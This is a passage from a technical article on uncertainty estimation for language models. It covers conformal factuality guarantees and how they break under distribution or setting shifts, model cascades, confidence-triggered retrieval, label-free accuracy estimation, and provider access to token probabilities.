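With 50 calibration answers and $\alpha = 0.2$, the method uses the 41st-lowest threshold. A new answer's threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when ranked with the other 50, so the chance that the chosen threshold is high enough is at least 41/51, or just over 80%. The method therefore guarantees that every remaining claim is true in at least 80% of answers, on average.

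Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. About a quarter of its biographies contained no false claims, and removing about half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. For questions from real Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For MATH problems, removing a tenth of the claims raised it by a similar amount.

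The best score in these tests counted how often a claim recurred in five other sampled answers, which requires only the text of the answers. A white-box score such as claim-conditioned probability could replace it, because the guarantee holds for any score, even a random one. A score that ranks claims better lets the system keep more true ones, but it does not have to be a calibrated probability.

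An answer with no claims left counts as fully factual, so a system can meet the target without being useful. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models that had reference texts in their prompts and found that strict targets left many answers empty. A small entailment model that compared each claim with the reference did at least as well as a large model asked for its confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation. If a reliable source is available, checking claims against it may therefore work better than measuring uncertainty and take less computation.

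Deleting claims can also break an argument, because later steps in a mathematical solution may depend on a deleted claim. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to keep claims that are both factual and coherent.

### When new questions are different

The guarantees do not cover new questions that differ from the calibration set. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) applies a conformal method to the opening steps of a reasoning chain, with a 5% limit on how often the accepted part contains an error. After calibration on arithmetic, that error rate was 14.8% on GSM8K word problems. Chen and colleagues found that factuality could fall below the target, especially on mathematics, when they used claims written by GPT-4 to set thresholds for Qwen3 4B.

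Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, which pushed factuality below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but it made the threshold stricter and left many more answers empty.

Cautious thresholds sometimes transfer well. *CARE* (2026), a method that limits omissions in medical summaries, stayed within its 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers between datasets and reached 15.5% in the other. Its thresholds had kept the rate well below the limit on the original data, so the rate could rise somewhat on new data without exceeding the limit.

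Changing a model's settings, such as its temperature, can invalidate a threshold even when the questions are similar. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studied a conformal method for multiple-choice questions that lists every option whose probability meets a threshold, aiming to include the right option for 90% of questions. For example, three options might have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1, where the second option is right and the threshold is 0.25. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the list no longer includes the right option.

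The researchers tested eight small models at four temperatures and three levels of quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. In one low-temperature setting on MMLU-Pro, the lists of answer options contained the right one for 90.2% of questions when the researchers calibrated in the same setting, but for an average of 63.9% when they calibrated in other settings. The effect varied in size between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the lists too cautious instead. One remedy is to calibrate in every setting the system might use and keep the most cautious threshold.

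### Passing hard questions to a larger model

A cascade sends every question to a small model and passes doubtful ones to a larger model. If the small model costs 1 unit per question and the large one 10, passing on 30% of questions costs an average of 4 units per question, compared with 10 for always using the large model. Sampling ten answers from the small model before deciding raises the average to 13 units, which is more than using the large model for everything. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* includes the cost of repeated sampling in its comparisons.

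Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, tested single-pass scores with two FLAN-T5 models from Google. They varied the share of questions the cascade passed on from none to all, and averaged the quality of its answers over that range. The table shows the percentage change in this average compared with passing on questions at random.

| Score | MNLI (classification) | TriviaQA | Swahili questions | French–English translation |
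|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-likelihood | −2.6 | −13.1 | +9.7 | +2.8 |
| Length-normalised log-likelihood | −0.3 | +3.6 | −5.2 | −1.0 |
| Lowest token probability | −2.0 | −13.1 | +7.1 | +2.8 |
| 80th percentile of token probabilities | +7.3 | +2.4 | −9.7 | +2.2 |
| Learned rule | +10.4 | +15.5 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

No fixed score worked well everywhere. In translation, the summed likelihood sent too many long outputs to the larger model, and the average sent too many short ones. Length was still a partly useful signal, because the longest translations often contained repeated text. The learned rule is a small neural network that combines the two likelihood scores with percentiles of the token probabilities. On 10 of 17 datasets, it was best or tied for best among the scores based on the small model's probabilities. Its large relative gain on TriviaQA amounts to only about one percentage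 point, because both models answered few questions correctly.

On tasks with right and wrong answers, the learned rule has another advantage, because Gupta and colleagues trained it to recognise questions that only the large model gets right. An uncertainty score is meant to predict only the small model's errors. Suppose the small model gets 30 of 100 very hard questions right and the large model gets 35. Passing these questions to the large model gains five right answers. If the small model gets 60 of 100 easier questions right and the large model gets 95, passing those on gains 35. The easier questions are better to pass on, although the small model is less uncertain about them.

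*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) gives each question to several small models and passes it to a larger model if their answers disagree in meaning. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tests mean token entropy and semantic entropy from five samples. It finds that mean token entropy was close to zero for both right and wrong answers from the small models it tested, and concludes that no threshold on token entropy can work at that scale. But in tests by Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, mean token entropy had an AUROC of about 0.73 for Phi-3.5-mini on mathematics, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every small model.

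If the budget fixes the share of questions passed to a stronger model, the scores only need to rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct. To guarantee an error rate, a developer also has to set the score threshold on labelled data. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) cites a cascade by Jung and colleagues that did this and used the strongest model up to 82.5% less often.

### Deciding when to look something up

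Low confidence can also trigger a search for information. In FLARE, a method from *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), the model drafts one sentence at a time, and the system keeps the draft if every token's probability is above a threshold. Otherwise, the system uses the draft as a search query, adds the results to the prompt, and has the model write the sentence again. FLARE matched or outperformed the other retrieval methods in the study on four tasks that required long answers.

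*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) compared uncertainty scores with more complicated systems for deciding when to search. The scores often led to answers of similar quality with less computation.

Low token probability is an imperfect trigger for a search. In the earlier example "She studied painting", the word "painting" had a probability of 0.30 partly because the sentence could have continued with a place instead. FLARE would start a search at any threshold above 0.30, even if the model could reliably give the correct subject. It would not search if every token in a false claim had a probability above the threshold.

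The value of a search also depends on whether the results would improve the answer. Chen and colleagues found that supplying a suitable reference text improved answers from Qwen3 models of every size they tested, but helped the larger models less on mathematics. As with cascades, ranking questions by score is enough to allocate a fixed number of searches, but deciding whether the errors prevented would justify the searches requires calibrated probabilities.

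### Estimating accuracy without labels

A company that runs a model may want to know how accurate it is on each kind of question without labelling the answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's Entropy Sentinel estimates this from the token entropies:

1. Calculate the entropy at each token of an answer from the 20 most likely tokens, and summarise the values with statistics such as the mean, maximum and percentiles.
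2. Train a small classifier on labelled answers to predict from these statistics whether an answer is right.
3. Average the predicted probabilities over all new answers of the same kind.

In one test, the classifier was trained on two mathematics benchmarks, one easy and one very hard, and used to estimate accuracy on eight other mathematics and science benchmarks. The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. For eight of the nine models, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at least 0.90.

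This use depends much more on calibration than on ranking, because a classifier that gives every answer the same probability can still estimate the group's accuracy perfectly. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found almost no relationship between a classifier's AUROC on individual answers and the error in its accuracy estimates.

The choice of training questions mattered more than the type of classifier. The median error fell from 20 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, with one training benchmark to 6 to 16 points with four. A much simpler method, which counts the answers whose maximum entropy is below a fitted threshold, had a median error of 8 points across all models and training sets, compared with 13 for the standard classifier.

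Results on chat conversations were weaker. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had another model grade the replies, then tested whether entropy could predict the average grade in each of 11 categories. The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four of the nine models, but could not be distinguished from zero for the other five. These correlations show whether the method can identify the weaker categories, but not how accurately it estimates their grades. The researchers recommend testing the method on the intended model and traffic, and retraining it whenever the generation settings change.

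### Getting the probabilities

The major providers offer limited access to token probabilities in late 2026. According to the user reports mentioned earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 series returns them only for the tokens the model generates, and Google's newer Gemini models return none. Anthropic's API offered none in 2025.

Likelihood thresholds, simple cascades and FLARE need only the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. Entropy Sentinel also needs the probabilities of alternative tokens. Match counts and discrete semantic entropy can be computed from text alone, but they need several answers to the same question.

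Another option is to feed the text to a second, open model and use that model's probabilities, as Cui and colleagues did for GPT-4. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) caution in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that this measures the open model's uncertainty instead of the original model's. Two models can give the same answer, that sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, one with high probability and the other with low probability, and the open model will give both answers the same score. The open model may also give a high uncertainty score to a correct answer about an obscure fact that only the larger, original model has learned. The score can still be useful for ranking answers, but a developer needs labelled answers from the original model to turn it into a probability of error.

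Two Python libraries, LM-Polygraph and UQLM, implement many of the scores. UQLM covers methods that use only text, methods that use token probabilities, judgments by another model, and combinations of these. Scores with the same name can follow different formulas, so a threshold set with one library may not work with the other.
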